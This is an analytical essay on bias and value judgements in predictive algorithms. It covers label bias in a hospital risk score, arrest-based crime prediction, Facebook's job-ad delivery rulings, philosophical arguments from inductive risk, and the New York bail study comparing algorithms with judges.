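The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same predictors and training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study came out, they were working together,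 without payment, on a version the company could use. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the health care industry had come since the study.

### Arrest as a label for crime

Courts that want to predict crime face a harder problem, because nobody has a complete record of who commits it. Developers usually have to use arrests or convictions, which depend on what the police notice as well as on what people do. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Lum and Isaac, who warn that if police concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, police records will over-represent those groups and neighbourhoods. A program trained on those records will score the same people as riskier. If the police use its scores to decide where to patrol, they will make more arrests in the same neighbourhoods, which will seem to confirm the scores.

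Giving a program more facts about each person can make the results worse when the labels are poor, though developers often hope the extra facts will compensate. Suppose a city has 4,000 people, divided by age and neighbourhood into four groups of 1,000. Young people are twice as likely to commit a crime as older people, and the neighbourhood makes no difference. But the police arrest 60% of offenders in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and 20% elsewhere.

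| Group of 1,000 people | Commit a crime | Police arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Young, heavily patrolled | 200 | 120 |
| Young, lightly patrolled | 200 | 40 |
| Older, heavily patrolled | 100 | 60 |
| Older, lightly patrolled | 100 | 20 |

Suppose the program has to flag half of these people. If its data includes only their ages, it flags the 2,000 young people. If the data also includes where they live, it flags everyone in the heavily patrolled areas, because older people there have a higher arrest rate (6%) than young people elsewhere (4%).

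| Facts the program uses | Arrested people it flags | Offenders it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 160 of 240 | 400 of 600 |
| Age and neighbourhood | 180 of 240 | 300 of 600 |

Adding the neighbourhood as an input makes the program better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. A developer who tests both versions against arrest records will therefore choose the one that predicts crime less accurately.

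A program trained on arrests estimates the chance that someone commits a crime multiplied by the chance that the police arrest them if they do. Adding a predictor helps if it mainly tracks crime and does harm if it mainly tracks policing. In this example, the harm begins once offenders in heavily patrolled areas are more than twice as likely to be caught as those elsewhere, because that outweighs the twofold difference in crime between young and older people. If the police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, arrests would understate crime but still rank the four groups correctly.

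Arrest records alone can't show which kind of predictor the neighbourhood is. If people in the heavily patrolled areas really committed three times as many crimes and the police were equally effective everywhere, the records could look the same. Using the neighbourhood would then be an improvement. To tell these situations apart, a developer needs other evidence, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime.

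Removing the neighbourhood might not be enough either. Previous arrests also depend on where a person lives, so they can bring back the same distortion. The hospital program's scores were also skewed by race, even though it never used race as a predictor.

Missing a court date is a more reliable target in this respect, because the court itself sees who turns up. But that doesn't make it a good measure of danger. Someone who misses a hearing because their bus broke down is recorded as failing to appear, but poses no obvious threat.

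### Who sees a job advert

Facebook's job adverts raise a different problem, because the program may have predicted its target quite well. The campaign group Global Witness paid to run adverts for real jobs on Facebook. A lawyer for one of the groups that later complained told Anadolu Ajansı that the adverts used gender-neutral wording and pictures (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) says the campaign's only targeting requirement was that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Global Witness chose an objective under which Facebook shows adverts to the people it predicts are most likely to click on the link.

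*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. In the Netherlands, according to Ekklesia, 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women, and 79% of those who saw one for a chef were men. The mix of men and women on Facebook can't explain these results, because adverts with the same instructions reached such different audiences.

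The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, say in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. According to experts cited in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025), the ruling is not legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case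 went further. The Institute did not find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged.

France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about gender in October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) quotes Meta as saying it disagreed with the decision and was "assessing our options".

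Meta argued in its defence that its algorithms try to reach the people who will be most interested. Napolitano reports that the company compared itself to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. This argument is reasonable if the objective is to get the most clicks for the advertiser's money. The regulators applied a different objective, that men and women should have equal access to information about jobs.

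The two objectives conflict whenever men and women click at different rates. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women who see a mechanic's advert click on it, and the advertiser can pay for 10,000 views. Showing it only to men would get 200 clicks, while showing it to equal numbers of men and women would get 150. A program that maximizes clicks would therefore exclude women completely because of a twofold difference in interest, even if it predicted both click rates perfectly. Facebook predicts clicks for individuals and not just for men and women as groups, so the real split is less extreme, but maximizing clicks still tends to favour men. Equal access in this example means a quarter fewer clicks, and someone has to decide whether it is worth that loss, which can't be determined from the click predictions.

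The magazine comparison is also imperfect because anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman on Facebook can't ask to see the mechanic's advert and won't know she has missed it. Her click habits may themselves reflect what Facebook has shown her before. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* notes that because the algorithm learns from clicks, it can build biased profiles and reinforce stereotypes.

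Employers may not share Meta's objective either. ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* describes Dolese, an American company that wanted to hire drivers and was happy to hire women. More than 20,000 people saw its advert, and 87% of them were men. Dolese wanted good drivers, who aren't necessarily the people most likely to click on an advert. ProPublica presents the case as evidence that delivery remained skewed even after a settlement stopped the algorithm from considering gender when finding an audience for job adverts. Meta's ban on advertisers targeting job adverts by gender has a similar limit, since Global Witness got its results without such targeting.

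### Whether a flawed target is still an improvement

Defenders of algorithms can accept all of this and argue that a poor proxy may still work better than what organisations do now. The hospital study gives this argument some support. Enrolment in the care scheme depended on doctors' decisions and administrative rules as well as the scores. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with those their own programs would have picked for the same number of places.

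| How the places are filled | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Filling the places by predicted cost, a flawed target, would have reached more illness than the real process did, but slightly fewer Black patients. Doctors in the real process were responding to the commercial program's scores, so it was not purely human. Some of its weakness may also come from eligibility rules, which the simulations ignored. Comparisons with human judges are further complicated by goals that nobody measured.

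The doctors did little to correct the skew. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, at its actual enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Human review of a program's output is therefore a weak remedy for a bad target, at least when the reviewers mainly see patients the program has already selected.

The last row of the table shows that predicting chronic conditions does better than both the cost target and current practice in both columns, using data the hospital already had. Beating current practice is therefore not enough to justify the cost target, because a better target is available at little extra expense.

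Another reply is that a label is easier to correct than a person's habits. Obermeyer and colleagues make a version of this argument when they write that "label biases are fixable". The manufacturer removed most of the measured gap by changing what the program predicted, without a new statistical technique. Changing the behaviour of thousands of doctors that quickly would be hard.

But the hospital case was unusually favourable. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests that measured illness more directly than bills did, the researchers had access to the program's scores and inputs, and the manufacturer was willing to cooperate. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their experience may not be typical. A court that wants to predict crime has no measure as direct as a blood test, because no record shows who committed the offences that the police missed. Victim surveys can help estimate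 how much crime an area has, but they rarely identify the offender.

Facebook's obstacle is more a conflict of interest than a lack of data. Meta can count how many men and women see each job advert and could change the delivery rule to narrow the gap, but it would lose some of the clicks that advertisers pay for.

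## Whether an accurate algorithm can be free of value judgements

Choosing a target means deciding what matters, so few people would call it neutral. But if a court has already chosen a target, has good labels for it, and has a program that predicts it accurately, only facts and arithmetic may seem to be left. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of people thought that algorithms can make decisions without human bias, while 58% thought that programs will always reflect it.

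Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists can work without value judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, bad or important. The best-known argument that scientists can't avoid them also applies to algorithms.

### The argument from inductive risk

The standard version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "as"). Scientists obviously choose which problems to study, and they have preferences like anyone else, but Rudner's opponents could reply that these influences lie outside scientific reasoning. He argued that value judgements are part of the reasoning itself, because scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Applied to predictions, his argument has four premises:

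1. To use a prediction, someone must accept it as probable enough to act on, which requires a threshold.
2. Evidence alone doesn't fix the threshold.
3. To fix it, someone must weigh the harms of each kind of error.
4. Weighing those harms is a moral judgement.

If all four are true, nobody can use a prediction without making a moral judgement.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Suppose tests make it 95% likely that the drug is safe and 95% likely that the buckles are sound. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, its maker needs to be 99.9% sure it is safe and should hold it back. If selling bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough and their maker can ship them. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so the decisions differ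 only because of the harm each mistake would do.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of acting on a conclusion that the evidence supports but that is false.

Adopting a standard threshold doesn't avoid the value judgement. Many researchers test at the 5% significance level, at which about one in twenty treatments that do nothing will appear to work. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Similarly, if a court uses its software's default setting and flags everyone above 50% risk, it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, even if nobody there intended to.

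The fourth premise is the least secure. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, agrees that setting a standard of evidence involves evaluation, but he objects that Rudner never shows that the evaluation has to be moral. An online shop that predicts which customers will return their shoes may only be weighing one financial cost against another. Whether the weighing is moral depends on what is at stake, and it is hard to see it as anything but moral when the possible errors are jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone who then misses a hearing.

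### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He argues that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

In Jeffrey's example, scientists test a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. The vaccine might be safe enough to give to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. If the scientists accept the hypothesis once and for all, they impose the same standard on the doctor and the vet, whereas reporting a probability lets each apply a suitable threshold. Jeffrey thus uses Rudner's point against him. Because the right threshold depends on the use, no single decision to accept a finding can suit all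 its uses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. His view also fits poorly with ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

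For algorithms, both men are partly right. Calculating a 20% risk doesn't require accepting a hypothesis, but a program's developers have to decide whether its probabilities are reliable enough to release. Suppose they test it on 100 defendants with a score of 20%, and 26 of them miss court. The extra six could be chance, or the true rate could be 30%. The developers can pay for more tests or release the program now. The sensible choice depends on how the court will use the scores, because an error of ten percentage points matters much less for text reminders than for detention.

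### Accepting a hypothesis without acting on it

In a 1960 paper that Audi discusses, the philosopher Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses rather than only assigning them probabilities. But he objected that accepting a hypothesis is different from choosing to act on it for some practical purpose. He thought scientists need a minimum probability for acceptance, but that it could come from the rules of scientific inference rather than their own preferences. A scientist who has committed to those rules would then need to make no further value judgements.

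On this view, scientists can weigh errors using only epistemic aims, those that concern knowledge. A strict threshold keeps more false claims out of science but also excludes more true ones, and a physicist can balance those two losses without considering the practical effects of decisions about drugs or defendants. Audi adds that a scientist could accept that a drug is non-toxic and still oppose its general use until it has been tested further.

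Levi didn't settle whether the rules of inference give every scientist the same threshold. His reply may protect the neutrality of a belief, but it also offers little help to a court, because a court that detains the people a program flags is acting on the program's predictions. A threshold that strikes the best balance for the growth of knowledge may be a bad one for deciding who goes to jail.

### Algorithms estimate risk and officials set policy

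A version of Jeffrey's reply appears in the current debate over pretrial algorithms. Sharad Goel, who studies these tools, argues in Stanford Engineering's *Exploring the use of algorithms in the criminal justice system* that algorithms are good at estimating risk "but they can't set policy", such as how many people to detain, whether to abolish money bail, or how much to spend on pretrial services. Goel also thinks humans should make the final decision, because no algorithm can account for every factor in every case.

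This division of labour has advantages. Two counties can use the same program with different thresholds, just as the doctor and the vet could use the same probability. A county can also change its policy without changing the program, and voters can hold officials responsible for the threshold they set.

An accurate algorithm can be free of value judgements only if its output leaves the choice of policy open. Goel says that pretrial tools usually rate defendants on a scale from 1 to 10. Somebody has to decide which probabilities count as an 8, and if judges treat 8 as the start of "high risk", that person has helped to set the threshold. Reporting a percentage instead would largely solve this problem.

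Judges may also defer to the score. Johnson cites research that found risk scores sway judges' rulings, often widening the sentencing gap between marginalised groups and others. Developers who can foresee this can't hold judges solely responsible for errors.

### Choices that officials never see

The most serious objection to the division of labour is that experts take risks on other people's behalf before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows that scientists take such risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, using research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

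Her clearest example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators relied on heavily. The researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists reclassified the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Their results led Maine to relax its regulation.

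A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will report few false tumours but miss some real ones, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and puts public health at risk. One who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make the opposite mistake, which risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because any leaning would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It couldn't fully work in this study because the two highest doses left visible liver damage, and most of the borderline cases came from rats given those doses.

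The number of animals matters too. Each dose group had 50 rats, so if the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance that it caused no tumours in its group. Scientists who saw no significant effect could conclude that the dose was safe, or that the study was too small to tell. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

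An official who reads only the final risk estimate can't correct for these decisions. The same is true in court. Suppose a clerk has to record whether defendants who arrived two hours late failed to appear. Recording them all as absent raises everyone's score, especially the scores of people who depend on unreliable buses. A judge who sees "30%" can't tell which rule the clerk followed.

Defenders of the division of labour can ask developers to disclose such rules and report how the scores would change under different ones. That would return many hidden choices to the officials. It would be less practical where experts make hundreds of individual judgements, as the pathologists did.

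Philosophers still disagree about how much Douglas's work achieves. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* contends that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey's and Levi's objections. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Those scientists are the closer comparison for people who build tools for courts.

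### Whether an algorithm could be value-free in principle

Johnson extends the debate to machine learning and distinguishes three things that "value-free" might mean. The first is that human values have no influence on an algorithm at all, which is clearly false, because the data record a society that people's values have shaped. The second is that engineers make neutral design decisions with the data they have, but in practice they often don't, since their employers want profits. The third, which interests Johnson most, is that an ideal engineer immune to such pressures could build a value-free algorithm, and she argues that even this engineer would fail.

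One of Johnson's reasons is underdetermination, the idea behind her functional account of bias. The same data fit many conclusions, so every learning program needs assumptions to choose between them. As she puts it, "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms".

A defender of neutrality could allow assumptions that serve epistemic values. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, replies that these values can't be separated from social ones. Kuhn values consistency with accepted theories. Longino points out that feminist scientists have reason to value novelty instead, because accepted theories have often supported the oppression of women. Evidence can't settle which value should take priority, so a scientist who prefers consistency may also be making a social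 choice.

Johnson also argues that a value such as simplicity takes on the assumptions of the society in which people use it. When US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity among researchers who took the male body as the standard.

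The Ambien case doesn't fully support her conclusion. The recommended dose was wrong for women, and testing men and women separately would have revealed this. Accuracy, an epistemic value, is enough to explain why the simple theory was bad. But the case does show that a social assumption can pass for a technical one for two decades. Douglas is more moderate. She agrees that the boundary between epistemic and other values is porous, but still finds the distinction useful for identifying which goals a value serves. The argument from inductive risk works even if the boundary is sharp.

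When researchers compare types of program, which one proves more accurate can depend on social choices. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, note that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, tends to do best with huge amounts of data and computing power, while other methods often do better with less. A contest with plentiful data therefore favours deep learning. They argue that making such contests the standard also favours centralised power over privacy and the environment. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, add that a benchmark's designers must decide which tasks are important enough to include, much as the designers of IQ tests decide which abilities count as intelligence.

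### Equally accurate programs with different verdicts

Underdetermination is relevant to courts in a practical form known as model multiplicity. Several programs can predict equally well overall and still disagree about particular people.

Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants in four groups of 250. One program uses only a defendant's age, and another uses only whether the defendant has missed an earlier hearing.

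| Group of 250 | Will miss court | Score from age | Score from record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, missed an earlier hearing | 110 (44%) | 30% | 30% |
| Young, clean record | 40 (16%) | 30% | 10% |
| Older, missed an earlier hearing | 40 (16%) | 10% | 30% |
| Older, clean record | 10 (4%) | 10% | 10% |

Both programs are perfectly calibrated. Each scores 500 people at 30%, and 150 of them miss court. Each scores the other 500 at 10%, and 50 of them miss court. The programs therefore tie on accuracy, AUC, the Brier score and every other measure that uses only the scores and outcomes. Yet if the county flags everyone above 20%, its choice of program changes the result for 500 of the 1,000 defendants, including young people with clean records, who are flagged only under the first program.

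The disagreement can be large even between much more accurate programs. When two programs give opposite verdicts, exactly one is wrong, so two programs that are each correct for 86% of defendants, like System A, could disagree on up to 28% of them.

In this example, a program that used both facts would do better than the other two. It would give young people with clean records a score of 16% and leave them alone. More information often helps, but it rarely removes the problem. A real file contains many facts, and only a handful of past defendants may share the same combination, so developers have to make assumptions about how the facts combine. Different assumptions can fit the records equally well.

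When programs tie on measured accuracy, the court has to choose between them on other grounds. It could choose the cheapest, the easiest to explain, or the one whose mistakes do the least harm. It could also toss a coin, but then it would be deciding that chance is an acceptable reason to flag one defendant instead of another. The choice most affects people whose risk is close to the threshold, because a small change in their score can change whether they are flagged.

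### A tool that reports only a probability

A defender of neutrality could still argue that a tool is free of value judgements if it only reports a calibrated probability and leaves every decision to a judge. COMPAS, the program at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, comes close to this in its stated use. Johnson notes that its maker's guide describes five steps in managing a case and says the program is used only in the first, assessment. People then interpret the score, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate the results.

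Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that calculating probabilities from fixed evidence might be value-free. Human scientists don't update their confidence exactly as probability theory requires, but a computer might come closer. She argues that this would still free few programs from value judgements, because most go on to classify people or trigger actions, and a rule that confined them to probabilities would leave them too limited to do their jobs. In her example, an image recognition program that switches on office lights is good enough if it is right 70% of the time, but one that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to be nearly perfect, and neither could do its job by only displaying a probability.

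The county's two programs show that part of an algorithm's work can still be neutral. Once someone has fixed the target, the labels and the facts to use, anyone can find the share of each group that misses court by counting, without weighing any harms. A judge who favours detention and one who opposes it would both count 110 absentees among the 250 young people who had missed an earlier hearing.

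But a defendant's score still depends on which facts someone chose to use. A young defendant with a clean record could have a 30% risk based on age alone and a 10% risk based on record alone. Both probabilities are correct, and calibration can't determine which one the judge should see. Using both facts gives a better estimate, but a county might decide that it is unfair to hold age against a defendant. That value judgement would change the score.

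The way developers train the program can matter too. With enough flexibility and data, the program should reach the same probabilities whichever proper score they use. Real programs fall short of this, so a developer who cares most about errors near the detention threshold, because of the harm they do, has a reason to prefer one score over another.

Johnson is therefore right that a tool can't become neutral just by reporting probabilities, but she seems to underrate how useful the neutral part, the estimate itself, can be. A judge can use a well-calibrated percentage to make a decision, just as people use a forecast of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A company that builds an automatic system can also let its customer or a regulator set the threshold in advance, which keeps the value judgement separate from the estimate even if no human reviews each case.

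### Why value-laden doesn't mean false or arbitrary

An algorithm's output can be true even if values enter its design. The county's decision to leave out age affects which probability the program reports, but that probability can still be exactly right for people with the same record. If a court chooses a lower threshold, it flags more people, but none of them becomes more likely to miss a hearing.

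Douglas accepts that values have no direct place in an argument about what is true. A pathologist who sees no tumour because they want dioxin to be safe is reasoning badly. But if a pathologist can't tell whether a growth is cancerous, they can legitimately consider the consequences of each mistake before classifying it, using values only to handle the uncertainty. Even this use can mislead readers who don't know about it, because a cautious classification and a confident one look the same in a table of results.

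It also doesn't follow that every choice of values is equally good. Douglas stresses that accepting a role for values doesn't make every argument a good one. Johnson doubts that one set of standards could suit every algorithm, but she wants experts to review each use, perhaps on boards like those that approve research on human subjects. Such a review would have little point if no choice could be better than another.

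Some choices are also easy to criticise once someone states them. A county that detains everyone with more than a 1% chance of missing court treats a missed hearing as 99 times as bad as a needless detention. Few officials would defend that ratio in public, though they might well defend the same threshold if it were called "cautious". Rudner thought scientists who make such judgements unconsciously leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". He wanted them to state precisely which value judgements they made and which others they could have made. A county could do the same by publishing its threshold, the ratio of harms it implies, and its reasons for accepting that ratio.

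## Showing that an algorithm outperforms human judges

People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh a missed hearing against a needless stay in jail, but the disagreement doesn't matter when one decision rule is at least as good as another on every listed goal and better on at least one. Economists call this dominance, and the dominant rule never does worse, however anyone weighs the goals. Neither System A nor System B dominates the other, because A raises fewer false alarms and B finds more absentees.

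The best-known attempt to show that an algorithm dominates human decision-makers is the New York bail study that Sunstein praised, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It analysed the cases of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whom a judge had to jail or release. State law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date. The algorithm used each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The researchers trained it on one set of cases and tested it on another.

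Judges released 73.6% of defendants. About 15% of those released missed court, which is 11.3% of all defendants, since people in jail can't miss court.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the program ranked as the riskiest 1%, although it gave that group a 62.6% chance of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested for a new crime, so the judges do not seem to have picked out people who were much safer than their records suggested.

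### Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done

Court records show whether released defendants returned to court, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. So if an algorithm would release someone a judge jailed, researchers have no outcome to check that decision against. This is called the selective labels problem, and it arises when outcomes are known only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

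Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom judges jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, researchers know whether that would have prevented a missed hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues also used the fact that some judges are much stricter than others, and that which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. They compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where strict and lenient judges should see similar defendants.

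Suppose, as an invented example, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Jailed | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 140 |
| Strict judge | 300 | 100 |
| Lenient judge, then jail for the 200 riskiest people released | 300 | 75 |

The last row uses the program's scores to choose 200 more people to jail from among those the lenient judge released. Because all of them were released, their outcomes are on record and don't have to be guessed. Jailing them prevents 65 missed hearings, while the strict judge, who also jails 200 more people than the lenient one, prevents only 40.

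The real comparison gave the same result. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed hearings. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%, or cut missed hearings by 32.9% while jailing the same number. Stricter judges were therefore not simply applying a lower threshold to the same risk ranking. The second most lenient fifth could have chosen all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

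This method assumes that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting hidden risks. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and the last row of the table would wrongly attribute the lenient judges' skill to the program. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that lenient judges don't have this unusual skill.

### Why the weights drop out

The researchers next simulated a policy in which predicted risk determines every decision. It would jail some people the judges released and release some they jailed.

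| | Jailed | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, allowing as many missed hearings | 154 | 113 |

In the second row, missed hearings fall by 24.7% with no extra jailing. In the third, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4% to 15.4% with no extra missed hearings.

To see why nobody needs to weigh the two goals, let *a* be the cost of a missed hearing and *b* the cost of jailing someone, as in the payoff function that Kleinberg and colleagues use. The total cost of a policy is

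*a* × *missed hearings* + *b* × *people jailed*.

Switching from the judges to the rule in the second row saves 28*a*, and switching to the rule in the third saves 110*b*. Both savings are positive whenever *a* and *b* are. A county could also toss a coin for each defendant to choose between the two rules. On average, it would jail 209 people and have 99 missed hearings, both fewer than under the judges.

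Dominance shows that the judges' decisions could be improved, but not which improvement to choose. A county that cares mostly about missed hearings would prefer the second row, and one that cares mostly about liberty would prefer the third. To choose between them, a county still has to compare *a* with *b*.

The abstract of the 2017 working paper gives maximum reductions of 24.8% in missed hearings and 42.0% in jailing, compared with 24.7% and 41.9% in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the country, this time predicting either a missed hearing or a new arrest. The gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

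### How bad the unseen outcomes could be

The simulated policy releases people whom judges jailed, which doesn't happen in the comparison of strict and lenient judges. The researchers used the outcomes of released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done. The estimate would be too optimistic if judges jail people because of warning signs that the files don't contain, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom.

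Lenient judges help here too, because their records can be used to limit how many of the jailed people would have missed court. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 people with the same record and releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. Based on this judge's records alone, the other 20 might all have missed court. But a lenient judge sees 100 similar people and releases 95, of whom 15 miss court. Even if the remaining five would all have missed court, that makes at most 20 per 100. Since 12 of the people the strict judge released missed court, at most eight of the 20 in jail would have done so.

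Worst-case assumptions of this kind leave 58.3% of the reduction in missed hearings and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing. The algorithm could then cut missed hearings by about 14%, or jailing by about 19%. Those gains are much smaller than the headline figures, but the algorithm doesn't need a large gain to dominate the judges.

### Goals that are missing from the list

An algorithm can outperform judges on the measured goal but do worse on other goals that matter to the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call the mistake of ignoring those other goals omitted payoff bias. They give the example of sentencing, where an algorithm might predict reoffending better than a judge does, but a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't record. Better predictions therefore wouldn't show that the algorithm chooses better sentences. The researchers studied bail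 decisions because the law gives judges a much narrower task there.

They still checked several goals that judges might have had in mind, including public safety, which New York judges might consider even though the law barred them from doing so. A program trained only to predict missed hearings would also have reduced every category of new crime, including violent crime, because people likely to miss court are often also likely to be arrested again. A program trained to predict murder, rape and robbery instead could have cut those crimes by 57.3% without jailing more people.

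Another was racial equity. When the program jailed the riskiest people and matched the judges' release rate, the Black share of the jail population rose slightly, from 57.3% to 59.8%. The unconstrained program therefore doesn't dominate the judges if this share counts as an outcome. For this reason, the researchers also tested versions with constraints. One had to release the same proportion of each racial group, which lowered the Black share of the jail population to 48.8%, the same as among all defendants. It still cut missed hearings by 23.0%, less than two percentage points short of the unconstrained program's reduction. The constrained program therefore beat the judges on both missed hearings and this measure of disparity while jailing no more people.

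Judges are a low benchmark for racial fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that two-thirds of the gap between New York's release rates for white and Black defendants came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning that it remained after accounting for differences in the risk of misconduct.

These checks cover the most obvious goals but can't show that the list of goals is complete. Suppose judges tend to release parents of young children, even those with a fairly high risk of missing court. The program has no data on who has children, so it might jail more parents while keeping the total number of people in jail the same. If it swaps 100 people per 1,000, and each person it newly jails suffers one and a half times as much harm as each person it frees, the swap adds as much harm as jailing 50 more people. Whether preventing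 28 missed hearings is worth that harm again depends on the weights the county gives to each.

A defender of the study could reply that judges should not have considered children, because the law limited them to flight risk. That is a good reason to say that the algorithm does the legal task better, but a weaker reason to say that it decides better overall, because the harm occurs whether or not the law allows judges to consider it.

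The list of actions can also be incomplete. The study treats bail as a choice between jail and release, and assumes that jail prevents people from missing court. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. If text reminders prevented a quarter of missed hearings, they would reduce the judges' 113 missed hearings to 85, as much as the algorithm does, without changing who goes to jail. A county could also use both the reminders and the algorithm.

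### When performance curves cross

The algorithm can produce a curve of results, from jailing hardly anyone to jailing nearly everyone. The results of the judges in the simulation are a single point, with 264 people jailed and 113 missed hearings. The algorithm dominates the judges because its curve passes below that point. This doesn't show that it would beat the same judges if a new law required them to jail far fewer people, or far more.

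In the following invented example, the algorithm is better at finding the few riskiest defendants. Because judges notice things that the files don't record, they do better than the algorithm when jailing more people.

| Jailed per 1,000 | Missed hearings with algorithm | Missed hearings with judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 140 |
| 300 | 85 | 75 |

The two curves cross somewhere between 100 and 300 people jailed. If a missed hearing is *k* times as bad as jailing someone, the algorithm's lowest total harm is the smaller of 100 + 120*k* and 300 + 85*k*, and the judges' is the smaller of 100 + 140*k* and 300 + 75*k*. When *k* is below about 4.4, using the algorithm and jailing 100 people does the least harm. Above that, using the judges and jailing 300 does. Someone who tested both methods only at a 90% release rate would conclude that the algorithm is superior, and someone who tested them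 only at 70% would conclude that the judges are.

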